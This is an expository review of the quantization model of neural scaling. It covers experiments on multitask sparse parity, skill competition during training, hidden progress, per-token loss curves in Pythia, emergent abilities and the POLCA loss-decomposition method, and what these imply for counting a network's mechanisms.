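A behaviour that draws on a very large number of facts may not need as many mechanisms. A network might store its facts as entries in something like a table and use a single procedure to look them up. Whether we count this as one mechanism or a million depends on whether we define the task as "recall where a person works" or "recall where Max Tegmark works". The distinction matters because a researcher who understood the procedure would understand how the network handles facts it had never been tested on, even without a list of the entries.

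Copying shows that one mechanism can handle varied inputs, since an induction head works for any pair of tokens. Michaud uses induction in the same interview as his example of a discrete algorithm inside a network. When he and his colleagues looked for quanta in Pythia, they left out tokens that simple copying could predict, partly because there were so many that they might have crowded out everything else. In the quanta model, induction is a quantum near the start of the Q Sequence. Feucht and colleagues found a separate route for copying the meanings of words, which brings the count for copying to two, still very few for so many different inputs.

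A network can also handle many inputs by combining a few mechanisms. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, redefine quanta as reusable computations that can take each other's results as input. They tested this on naming numbers, where the network reads digits such as 346 and writes "three hundred forty six". There are 999,999 numbers with up to six digits, but their English names can all be built from a few dozen words and a small set of rules.

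They trained a small transformer on 300 of these numbers and saved copies of it throughout training. For each copy, they measured how much a training step on the whole dataset would improve each prediction. They then looked for groups of predictions that benefited at the same times, adding groups one by one until the next would have explained less than 3% of the variation. This gave 13 candidate quanta. A simplified model with those 13 units, each active only for some inputs, used 35.7% of the parameters and chose the same next token as the transformer 84.7% of the time.

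Minniti and colleagues also wrote an ordinary program for naming numbers, divided it into 20 quanta, and trained a network with that structure. The network named 97.8% of the test numbers correctly, compared with 84.2% for a transformer with roughly the same number of parameters.

So 20 quanta are enough for a task with nearly a million inputs, and the word "necessarily" is too strong. The result for the unmodified transformer is weaker. Its 13 quanta do not account for about 15% of its predictions, and a finer version of the same analysis found 22, so the count depends on how fine the analysis is. Minniti and colleagues have not yet checked whether changing a quantum in the simplified model has the same effect as changing the matching part of the transformer.

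The transformer also made its largest errors on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, which were rare in the 300 training examples. Even this regular task seems to have a short tail of rare cases. No one has written a 20-step program for ordinary language, which has many more exceptions than number names.

Counting becomes harder still if quanta share parts. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for usually adding up skills as if they were independent, which leaves out how one skill builds on another, a limitation Michaud and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, found on a synthetic task that a network sometimes has to train on broad data to learn a narrow skill, because that skill depends on others. It also reports that skills are often not confined to particular components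 that a researcher could remove. Two quanta that use many of the same neurons may still do separate jobs, but a method that counts components will not find a clean boundary between them.

Learning skills at different times is also weak evidence that a network uses separate parts for them. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) studies a two-layer network that learns many small tasks at once without separating them internally. Because the tasks' frequencies follow a power law, training adjusts parameters for a common task much faster than those for a rare one. The network therefore finishes one task before it makes much progress on the next, as though each had its own module. A series of sudden improvements could come from a network whose parts are thoroughly shared between tasks.

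Even for a fixed behaviour, the number of mechanisms may depend on the training data. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on simple functions and on complex functions that could be built from them. When both kinds came up about equally often, the network learned the simple ones first, as we would expect if it then reused them. When the complex ones came up five times as often, the network learned most of them first, apparently without building them from the simple ones. The target functions were the same in both cases. A developer might be able to change how many mechanisms a behaviour has without changing what the network does, although so far the evidence comes only from small artificial tasks.

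### The prediction that remains

Suppose that the quanta behind a behaviour are separate mechanisms, scattered fairly evenly along the Q Sequence, and that α is well below 1. The models then predict that researchers will keep finding new mechanisms as they sample more, and more varied, examples of the behaviour. The total should grow roughly as m^(1/(1+α)), where m is the number of examples, and a circuit found on one type of prompt should leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

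If a behaviour has 1,000 quanta and α is 0.4, 100 random examples should reveal about 33 mechanisms, 1,000 examples about 150, and 10,000 examples about 520. A circuit for the most common quantum would account for 34% of the behaviour's gain, or 17% if α were 0.083. Even on these assumptions, the best single circuit may explain a substantial minority of a behaviour, though most circuits would explain far less.

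The prediction would fail for a behaviour if the number of mechanisms levelled off early. If researchers found a dozen mechanisms in 1,000 varied examples and no more after 100,000, and those dozen accounted for nearly all of the network's performance, the behaviour would not have a long tail. The prediction would fail even more clearly if a single circuit worked on examples of every kind.

A count of mechanisms can easily come out too low or too high. If the prompts come from only a few templates, the count will plateau whatever the network is like. If noise makes a method split one mechanism into several, the method will go on finding "new" ones indefinitely. Researchers can reduce the second problem by checking, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did, whether a circuit from one group of prompts also works on another before they count the groups as separate mechanisms.

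A plateau for one behaviour would not refute the quantization model, since the behaviour might depend on only a few common quanta. Evidence against the model would have to concern the whole network, such as a finding that the mechanisms a larger network adds are mostly useful on common tokens.

### What this means for taking a network apart

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues concluded that if their hypothesis is correct, understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta. They suggested that researchers might then translate each quantum into something more readable, such as code, and eventually run the code instead of the network. Michaud was less confident in an interview that year, where he called the idea very exciting if true but expected real networks to be trickier than the theory. He was not sure it was even the right way to think about them.

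The number-naming model is a small example of what they had in mind, since it turns a network into a short list of units that a computer can run. For a language model, the list could be too long to be useful. If α were as low as 0.083, a researcher who had described the 83,000 most useful quanta of the million-quanta network would have explained 90% of its gain but only 8% of its mechanisms. That would be enough for some purposes, but it might not be enough for someone worried about a rare and dangerous behaviour, because the mechanism behind it could easily be among the other 917,000.

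In a 2026 essay, Michaud gives three accounts of how a network changes internally as it scales up. In the first, the quantization model's account, the network keeps its existing mechanisms and adds ever rarer ones. In the second, scaling reorganises everything. In the third, the network adds mechanisms that are useful on many tokens but hard to learn. He calls the first account the worst case for extracting the whole network, since most of the work would go into an enormous number of mechanisms that each matter very little.

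The third account would change the sampling calculation. A loss curve depends on how much each new mechanism lowers the mean loss, which is its use frequency multiplied by its average benefit on the tokens where it applies. The quantization model assumes that the frequency falls from one mechanism to the next while the benefit stays the same. The same curve would result if later mechanisms were all common and each helped a little less than the one before. A few prompts would then be enough to find examples of nearly all of them. For example, a mechanism that helps with one token in ten is almost certain to appear in a sample of 100 tokens. Researchers would have few rare cases to look for, but they would have to separate a great many mechanisms acting at once on every prompt.

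Minniti and colleagues' theory allows for both the first and third accounts. They estimate that the time a network takes to learn a quantum is proportional to the quantum's difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by how often the quantum is used. A network may therefore learn a quantum late because it is rare or because it is hard. In the number-naming transformer, the later quanta tended to be rarer, which fits the first account, but by a rough measure they were also more difficult relative to their frequency.

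Under the second account, scaling reorganises a network's mechanisms, so the circuits that researchers trace in GPT-2 small may have no counterpart in a larger model, and they would have to start their list of mechanisms again with each generation. Under the first account, a circuit remains valid as networks grow, and its share of the gain shrinks only slowly. With α at 0.083, a quantum that supplies 11% of the gain in a network with a million quanta would still supply 8% in a network that had learned every quantum.

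## Experiments on synthetic tasks with known subtasks

Nobody knows in advance which quanta a body of text requires, or how often it requires each one. Michaud and colleagues therefore first tested their model on artificial data, where they could choose the subtasks and their frequencies.

### Multitask sparse parity

The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the string contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. In a sparse parity problem, the answer is the parity of only a few of the bits, and a network has to learn from examples which ones. Michaud and colleagues combined many of these problems into one task, called multitask sparse parity. Every input starts with a row of control bits, one for each subtask. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position determines the subtask. The remaining bits, called task bits, are random, and each subtask uses the parity of its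 own fixed subset of them.

For example, suppose there are three subtasks and eight task bits, and the input is 010 01101001. The second control bit is on, so the network has to solve subtask 2. If subtask 2 uses the second, fifth and seventh task bits, their values are 1, 1 and 0, and the answer is 0. Now suppose the task bits stay the same but the first control bit is on instead. If subtask 1 uses the first, third and sixth task bits, their values are 0, 1 and 0, and the answer is 1.

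A network that has found only two of the three bits that determine the parity still can't do better than chance, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss on each subtask is therefore 1 bit until the network has found all three, and close to zero afterwards. The quantization model assumes almost exactly this all-or-nothing pattern for each quantum.

The main experiment had 500 subtasks and 100 task bits. Each subtask used three of the bits, out of 161,700 possible sets of three. The frequencies followed the model's power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained them for 200,000 steps on batches of 20,000 new examples. To measure the effect of limited data, they also trained networks repeatedly on fixed sets of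 10,000 to 5 million examples.

The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped steeply, generally earlier for more common subtasks. The mean loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law in training time, data and network size. Results for network size were noisier, possibly because a network's random starting values affect which subtasks it learns.

### Where the measurements departed from the theory

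The theory assumes that the number of steps needed to learn a subtask is proportional to 1/p, where p is the subtask's frequency. Michaud and colleagues found that it was proportional to p^(−0.81), counting a subtask as learned once its loss was below 0.1 bits. A subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than the predicted ten. The mean loss also fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

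The faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of this gap. Using p^(−0.81) in the model's derivation raises the predicted exponent from 0.29 to 0.35. The finite number of subtasks may explain some of the rest. The formula assumes infinitely many quanta, but the experiment had 500, so the loss from unlearned subtasks approaches zero sooner. Going from 10 to 100 learned subtasks reduces the unlearned share about fourfold when there are 500 subtasks, compared with 2.5-fold when there are infinitely many.

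The exponent for data was also too high when α was small. Michaud and colleagues traced this to their stopping rule, which ended each run when the mean test loss was lowest, before the network had learned every subtask it could. When they also counted the subtasks this rule had left out, the number learned grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the number of examples, as the theory predicts. This supports the model better than the loss exponents do, because it is a direct count of subtasks.

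### An exactly solvable version

The quantization model assumes that a network learns a skill suddenly but doesn't describe how. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* derives the learning curve from a simple model whose training is easy to follow. This simple model starts with a function for each skill that gives the right answer on that skill's examples and zero on all others. It only has to learn how strongly to use each function. That strength is the product of two adjustable parameters, and its correct value is 1.

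The two parameters are like the weights in two successive layers of a network. Each grows at a rate proportional to the other, so growth is slow while both are small and speeds up as they increase. If the strength of skill k starts at r, then after T steps it is

R(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/r − 1)·e^(−2η·p(k)·T))

where η is the size of the training step. The curve is S-shaped, with a long flat start, a steep rise and a levelling off. Frequency and time appear only as the product p(k)·T, so a skill that is half as common takes exactly twice as long. This reproduces the quantization model's exponents for data, training time and number of parameters.

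To compare the model with a real network, the paper used five parity subtasks, each with 3 relevant bits out of 32, and α = 0.6. The network, which had 1,000 hidden neurons, had to learn which bits matter, so it learned more slowly than the model, which starts with the right functions. On a single subtask, it was slower by a factor of 22. Adjusted by that factor alone, the model roughly predicted when the network would learn each of the five subtasks. Similar fits on one subtask suggested that a network needs about 800 examples of a subtask and about four hidden neurons to learn it, and these numbers also held for all five. In a small transformer, the time at which each subtask began to improve followed the same rule.

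The model fit less well in the details. The network took longer than the model to finish learning a skill, because several neurons contributed to each skill and some were slow. Narrow networks also sometimes learned a rare subtask instead of a common one, which contradicts the strict order of the Q Sequence.

### Skills that compete during training

In the solvable model, learning one skill has no effect on the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found a simple exception. They trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long, and it began to improve quickly only once the network had learned the more common one. They call this the Domino effect.

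Their explanation concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Under plain gradient descent, the changes for the two tasks add up, and the rarer task improves slowly from the start. Another rule uses only the sign of each component of the gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. The common task has a much larger gradient, so it determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient vanishes and the rarer task determines the signs, with steps just as large. The rarer task then takes twice as long as the common one, however rare it is. Adam, the optimiser in the 2023 experiments, behaves somewhere between these two rules.

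Liu and colleagues summarise the competition in an equation. If u(i) is the fraction of skill i that the network has yet to learn, its rate of decrease is proportional to

p(i)·u(i) / (p(1)·u(1) + p(2)·u(2) + … + N₀)

where N₀ stands for effort wasted on noise. Each skill gets a share of a fixed amount of learning, in proportion to its frequency and to how much of it remains. Take two skills with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and no waste. By the time the network has learned 90% of the common skill, it has learned 23% of the rare one. The rare skill reaches 90% after only 1.7 times as long, although it is nine times rarer.

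If the frequencies differ enormously, the network learns the skills strictly one after another, each in the same amount of time. This limiting case is the Domino model. The time needed to reach a skill is then proportional to its rank instead of to 1/p, and the loss falls as the number of steps to the power of −α. For the 2023 experiment, the predictions compare as follows:

| | Steps needed to learn a subtask of frequency p | Exponent for training steps (α = 0.4) |
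|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | p^(−1) | 0.29 |
| Domino model | p^(−0.71) | 0.40 |
| Measured in 2023 | p^(−0.81) | about 0.45 |

The measured learning times lie between the two predictions, as we would expect with Adam. The loss exponent is higher than both, which may again be because there are only 500 subtasks. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four settings of Adam and a range of values of α. For the settings that performed best, the exponents tended to fall between the two models' predictions.

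The exponents also varied with the settings, although the subtasks and their frequencies were the same, which makes it harder to infer the distribution of quanta from a learning curve. The Domino model predicts equal exponents for parameters and training steps, which agrees with the refitted Chinchilla data, but Liu and colleagues do not claim that it fully describes how language models scale.

In a further experiment, a network learned two skills one after the other because they shared parameters. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary network to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99% of the time. In almost all of 100 runs, learning to square the second number took at least twice as long as learning to square the first. When they split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each number, the halves learned in about the same time in most runs.

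### Subtasks that build on others

The subtasks in multitask sparse parity are independent of each other, unlike most skills that can be learned from text. *On the creation of narrow AI* changes the task so that several control bits can be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the bits in the corresponding subsets. If each subset has four bits and four control bits are on, the network has to compute the parity of 16 bits. It can do this directly or compute the four smaller parities first and combine them.

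The paper used 64 task bits and networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. When the training data contained the four simple subtasks and the composite one in equal parts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite subtask within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When the data contained only the composite subtask, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples, even though they saw five times as many examples of it. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, so it isn't surprising that these networks failed to find the right 16 directly.

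All five subtasks were equally common in the mixed data, yet the networks learned the simple ones first, so frequency alone did not determine the order. The number of examples a network needed to learn a given skill also depended on what else was in the data, whereas the quantization model assumes that this number is fixed.

It is less certain how the simple subtasks helped. Networks with two hidden layers learned much faster than networks with one, as we would expect if the first layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. Of the 40 networks with one hidden layer, 19 succeeded. But even networks with one hidden layer learned the composite subtask sooner when the data included the simple ones, so combining results from an earlier layer can't be the whole explanation.

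Liu and colleagues found a similar dependence on a smaller scale. Their network had to compute the parity of two bits, of two other bits, and of all four together. It began to learn the third task just after it had learned the first two. When they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned the new task much later. Both versions of the third task used four bits, so the delay suggests that the network had been using its results for the first two tasks.

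*On the creation of narrow AI* then examines whether different skills use different neurons. Its networks learned two unrelated composite subtasks, each with its own three simple subtasks. The paper measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the first composite subtask, then removed the least important neurons. If the two skills used separate neurons, removing as many neurons as possible without losing the first skill should have destroyed the second.

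Often the removal did not work. Performance on both subtasks fell quickly, and after 1,000 further training steps on the first subtask alone, the network could often do the second to some extent as well. A network cannot learn a composite subtask from nothing in so few steps, so parts of both mechanisms must have survived in the same neurons. The overlap varied widely with the random starting values, and in some networks the two skills were separate enough for the removal to work.

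The paper also forced the two skills apart by training the networks further on only the first subtask, with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights, added up over all the neurons. This penalty pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero, so the first skill ended up in fewer neurons and the networks lost the second. This shows that a network can do the first subtask with a small set of neurons, but not that the original network had such a set.

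The paper reports a similar result from removing neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in Python code. After a moderate amount of further training, it made no difference whether the removed neurons were those that seemed least important for Python or were chosen at random. Both tests concern individual neurons, chosen by a simple method, so two mechanisms could still be distinct patterns of activity across the same neurons.

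### Progress that the loss does not show

Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that a network learning a single sparse parity problem makes continual progress during the long plateau before its loss suddenly drops. The drop is therefore not the moment when the mechanism appears. The gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits from early on, and each training step amplifies the difference a little, but this progress doesn't show up in the loss or the error rate. Their analysis rules out the possibility that the network searches blindly until it happens to find the right bits, which would also produce a long plateau.

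The formula from the solvable model shows how this can happen. The loss on a skill is proportional to (1 − R)². Suppose the strength R rises from 0.001 to 0.01, then to 0.1, then to about 0.53. Each increase takes roughly the same amount of training, but the loss falls by 2% in the first period, 17% in the second and 72% in the third. Someone who looked only at the loss would say that the network learned the skill in the third period, although the same process was happening throughout.

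In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such progress inside small transformers that they trained on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and searching a graph. In six of the tasks, the loss barely improved as they increased training compute, and then dropped rapidly. In several tasks, a linear classifier could read intermediate results, such as the bits carried in an addition, from the network's activations while the loss was still nearly flat. They call these early intermediate results quiet features.

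To find out whether the networks used these features, Naidu and colleagues removed the direction in the activations that the classifier had relied on. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from nearly zero to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. In graph search, removing the list of points still to visit raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13. Removing the next bit of the first number made no difference in 16-bit addition but a large difference in 32-bit addition.

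These tests are less conclusive about the plateau. In the addition tests, the loss was already close to zero before removal, so the networks had finished learning. The tests show that a finished network relies on the carry, but not that it relies on the same representation that formed earlier. Naidu and colleagues also report that many quiet features became harder to detect as training continued, perhaps because the networks had replaced them.

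Hidden progress is a minor problem for the quantization model's account of scaling, which depends only on when the loss falls, but a more serious one for the claim that quanta are indivisible and that a network has either learned each one or not. If addition is one quantum, a network can learn part of it. If the carry is a separate quantum, it is useless until the network learns the rest of addition, and the loss is no longer a simple sum over quanta. In either case, counting sudden drops in the loss underestimates how many parts a network has built.

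### What carries over to language

The parity experiments show that when subtask frequencies follow a power law, many abrupt improvements can add up to a smooth scaling curve in a real network. This wasn't certain beforehand, since the network might have learned the subtasks in some other order or all at once. The experiments can't show that language works the same way, because the experimenters built the relevant properties into the data. They chose the number of subtasks and their frequencies, and marked every example with its subtask. They also chose a problem on which partial knowledge doesn't help, whereas in ordinary text, knowing that the next word is probably a noun lowers the loss.

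The subtasks also share almost no structure that a network could exploit. The relevant bits for each subtask are chosen at random, so learning one subset gives the network no information about the others. In contrast, a single induction head can copy any pair of tokens.

Even in multitask sparse parity, a network might not need a separate circuit for each of the 500 subtasks. Examples of the same subtask tend to have more similar gradients than examples of different subtasks, which suggests some separation. But a network could in principle store a table of which bits belong to which subtask and use one procedure to compute the parity, much as it might look up facts about different people. The widest networks in the 2023 experiment had 500 hidden neurons. If every subtask needed about four neurons of its own, as the fit in the five-subtask experiment suggests, these networks would have room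 for only 125 subtasks, and one that learned more would have to use some neurons for several subtasks.

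## Loss curves on single tokens

Under the quantization model, if skills are discrete and each token needs only one, the loss on a given token should stay flat as language models grow, drop once when a model is large enough to have learned the skill, and then stay flat again. Researchers can check this with several sizes of the same language model, even though ordinary text, unlike the inputs in multitask sparse parity, has no labels for its subtasks.

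### The Pythia measurements

Michaud and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a set of language models of many sizes trained on about 300 billion tokens of The Pile, a large public collection of text. They used seven of the models, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back. They recorded each model's loss on each of about 10 million tokens from the test portion of The Pile.

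The exponent of 0.083 for the mean loss describes only the six smaller models. It is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020).

Token losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models predicted a larger share of tokens almost perfectly. These tokens add very little to the mean loss, which comes mostly from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits. The scaling exponent therefore mainly describes progress on tokens that the models still predict badly.

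In the parity experiments, the distribution of losses has two peaks, near 1 bit and near zero, but the distribution for Pythia is not bimodal. This is only weak evidence against discrete skills, because tokens in ordinary text start at different losses (a rare surname is harder to guess than a comma) and many can't be predicted with certainty even by an ideal model. Even if the loss on every token fell in a single sudden drop, the different starting and final losses could fill the gap between the peaks.

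Following one token across model sizes avoids this problem, since it compares the token only with itself. The loss on some tokens dropped at one size, as the simple version of the quanta model predicts, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues found a spectrum of curves between the sharpest and the smoothest.

### Tokens that depend on several quanta

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" interprets tokens with sharp loss curves as monogenic, meaning that they depend on one skill, and tokens with gradual curves as polygenic, meaning that they depend on several. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". A very small model might have a loss of 12 bits. The loss might fall to 7 bits in a model that has learned to predict a place name, to 3 bits in one that has also learned to predict a capital city, and to almost zero in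 one that has learned the fact itself. Each skill takes a fixed amount off the loss and so multiplies the probability of "Paris", by 32, 16 and about 8 respectively. The loss curve would have three steps, and with more, smaller steps it would look smooth.

If this is right, most tokens involve several mechanisms at once. A researcher who traced the circuit that retrieves the fact about France would have explained only 3 of the 12 bits, even on the prompt they studied.

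A sharp curve doesn't guarantee that a token is monogenic, because successive Pythia models are far apart in size. If a token depends on two quanta, and a network is equally likely to learn each of them at any of the six steps in size, it will learn both in the same step one time in six, and the token will look monogenic.

A more serious difficulty is that polygenicity can make almost any result fit the theory. A sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline as many, and enough small steps can add up to approximate any falling curve. Michaud shares this worry. A curve that rose with model size would be harder to explain, since quanta never raise the loss in the basic model. But a gradual fall is equally compatible with a single mechanism that steadily improves. Michaud and colleagues also said in 2023 that scaling might change everything a network learns, in which case the steps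 in a curve would not correspond to added quanta.

The shape of one token's loss curve can't settle this. More useful evidence would be a drop that recurs when researchers retrain the model, or a group of tokens that improve together because they need the same skill.

### Sharp drops and random seeds

The 2023 study trained one model of each size. A model's loss depends partly on its random seed, the number that determines choices such as the parameters' starting values. Michaud and colleagues warned that some of their sharp drops might be noise. They suggested training each size with several seeds to see whether the mean loss across seeds still dropped suddenly.

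In his January 2026 essay, Michaud reports comparing single-token loss curves across several seeds of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Many of the apparently sharp drops depended on the seed, but some stayed sharp across all the available seeds. The 2023 curves therefore made too many tokens look monogenic, though noise does not explain all the sharp drops.

A drop that depends on the seed may still reflect a learned skill. In the parity experiments, narrow networks sometimes learned a rare subtask instead of a more common one, and small language models may also differ in which rare skills they learn. Averaging over seeds can hide sudden drops. If the loss on a token falls suddenly from 8 bits to zero in each of ten runs, but at a different point in each, the mean falls in steps of 0.8 bits and looks gradual.

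Researchers could distinguish a real skill from noise by looking at other tokens that need the same skill. If a model has learned the skill by chance in one run, its loss on all of these tokens should drop together. Random variation on a single token would not change the loss on the others.

If the seed determines which skills a network learns, the Q Sequence can hold only approximately, with common skills appearing reliably and rarer ones varying from run to run. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* cites a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues that added 50 Pythia training runs and found consistent phases of learning across seeds and model sizes. Even with consistent phases, individual skills could still vary a good deal between runs.

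### Abrupt abilities and the choice of metric

A related dispute is about emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones suddenly show. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the task. Their central claim, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), is that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make abilities seem to emerge, while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable improvement.

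Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it will answer 0.1% of questions correctly. At 70% per token, it will answer 3% correctly, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. Someone who looked only at the final score would see almost no progress and then a rapid rise, although the model had been improving on each token all along.

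According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves. They accepted that some real discontinuities might exist and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the networks.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument undermines sudden jumps in benchmark scores as evidence for quanta, but it can't by itself explain a sharp drop in the loss on a single token, because the loss is continuous and has no pass mark. Progress is also easier to see in the loss than in the probability: if the loss falls steadily from 20 bits to zero, the probability of the right token is still below 0.1% at the halfway point, and nearly all of its rise comes at the end. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss for each token, so their sharp curves have to come from the models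 or from noise. They did accept Schaeffer's other claim, that gradual improvement seems typical of language models.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also provides evidence of abrupt change on continuous metrics. It used two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, to test models at intermediate points in training. Besides accuracy, it measured two continuous metrics: the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the model's general training loss had fallen below a threshold.

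The threshold remained after a change to a continuous metric, so the scoring rule can't fully explain it. But a benchmark combines questions on many subjects, and a model is unlikely to have learned all of them at a common threshold. The threshold may reflect something that every question requires, such as matching an answer to its letter.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation. A change to the whole model at once differs from the quantization model, in which skills arrive separately and mostly affect different tokens.

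In his 2026 essay, Michaud also discusses what he calls the weak quanta hypothesis, which, as the name suggests, is weaker than the original. The curves on single tokens could support a more modest claim, that networks learn some skills abruptly, while leaving open whether the gradual curves hide discrete steps. But if only some skills are discrete, their frequencies need not explain the scaling law, and a list of them would not be a complete account of the network.

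### Splitting a token's loss by direction

If gradual curves do hide separate steps, it should be possible to isolate them. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for this called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). POLCA follows one model through training instead of comparing models of different sizes, and it directly addresses the problem of polygenic tokens.

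A training step moves all the parameters at once. We can describe that movement as a sum of movements along different directions in parameter space, just as we can describe a walk across a field as so many metres north and so many east. POLCA works out how much each direction contributed to the change in a token's loss. To a first approximation, the contribution of direction b is

(g·b) × (Δθ·b)

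where g is the token's gradient, Δθ is the change in the parameters, and each product in brackets measures how far a vector points along b. Suppose that the gradient has a component of −2 along one direction and +1 along another, and that training moves the parameters by 0.1 along the first and 0.05 along the second. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.05. The ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.15.

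At regular intervals during training, Kangaslahti and colleagues found the direction of sharpest curvature, along which the gradient of the mean loss was changing fastest. They added it to a list, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. They later discarded directions along which the mean loss had risen overall, because these probably reflected oscillation. The full method also corrects for curvature, but this made little practical difference.

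For each token and direction, they summed the contributions over time to get a separate curve. They then grouped tokens with similar curves, one direction at a time, so a token could belong to different groups along different directions. This allows for polygenic tokens, whereas grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves puts each token in at most one group.

They first tested POLCA on a task with known skills. A transformer with three layers and about 9 million parameters learned to add two three-digit numbers, and they analysed 5,000 digits of its answers, using up to 50 directions. Getting a digit right requires knowing which column it is in and, often, adding a 1 carried from the column to its right. When they grouped the ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the columns, but no group captured carrying. In the group that came closest, 51% of digits involved a carry. Random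 numbers would give about 45% in the tens column and just under 50% in the hundreds, so this is barely better than chance.

The best POLCA group was 97% carries and contained 74% of all the carries that POLCA had assigned to groups. A group counted as a hidden breakthrough if its curve bent most sharply after training step 1,000, when the mean loss had already levelled off. Hidden breakthroughs made up 36% of the POLCA groups and none of the groups from ordinary loss curves.

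The comparison of the best groups is slightly unfair because POLCA produces a new set of groups for each direction, so it has many more chances to find a good one. A fairer comparison is with an older method that attributes changes in loss to individual parameters, applied to the 50 parameters with the largest final values. The older method's best group was 79% carries, and only 2% of its groups had hidden breakthroughs.

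They also tried other sets of directions:

| Directions | Carries in the best group | Groups with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| POLCA's directions | 97% | 36% |
| The same procedure with the training checkpoints shuffled | 86% | 30% |
| Random directions | 90% | 3% |

Random directions separated carries nearly as well as the chosen ones, so finding a carry group along some direction does not show that the network carries digits in that direction. But the breakthroughs almost disappeared along random directions. A random direction probably mixes a little of every change in the network, so its curves would look smooth for the same reason that the mean loss does. The result also means that the number of breakthroughs depends on how the researcher divides up parameter space, which makes it a poor estimate of the number of mechanisms.

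In a second experiment, they trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and analysed 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The group's loss curve along one direction dropped suddenly, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

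Along another direction, the loss sometimes fell on appositive noun phrases, which rename something just mentioned, and rose on similar-looking phrases that were items in a list. At other times the pattern reversed. Both groups improved over training because the falls were generally larger than the rises, but changes that helped one group temporarily hurt the other. The basic quantization model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that learning a quantum can only lower the loss.

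The Wikipedia results are harder to evaluate because nobody knows the true skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues assigned the labels partly by hand, after a program had filtered the groups by part of speech. A grammatical pattern shared by some tokens is not necessarily what the network computes. They also required each group to have at least 300 tokens, or 2.4% of the sample. If every token needed one quantum and the quantization model's frequencies were right, only the three most common quanta could form groups that large at α = 0.083, and only the six most common at α = 0.4. The method therefore can't show whether skills have a long tail.

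The addition experiment is the better evidence for polygenic tokens because it shows that a smooth loss curve can combine at least two things a network learns, and that researchers can sometimes separate them. Kangaslahti and colleagues go further and suggest that a breakthrough marks a naturally discrete concept, which a model has either learned or not. That is less certain, because networks learning parity and other synthetic tasks made steady internal progress before their loss suddenly fell.

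### The order in which skills appear

The Q Sequence implies that different networks should learn skills in roughly the same order, at least if they train on similar text. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests a stronger claim, the implicit curriculum hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, skills appear in a stable order across models, and a skill built from simpler ones appears after them.

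The paper tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 tasks at about 20 points during training. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple operations together, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in uppercase. A task counted as learned when accuracy first reached 80%.

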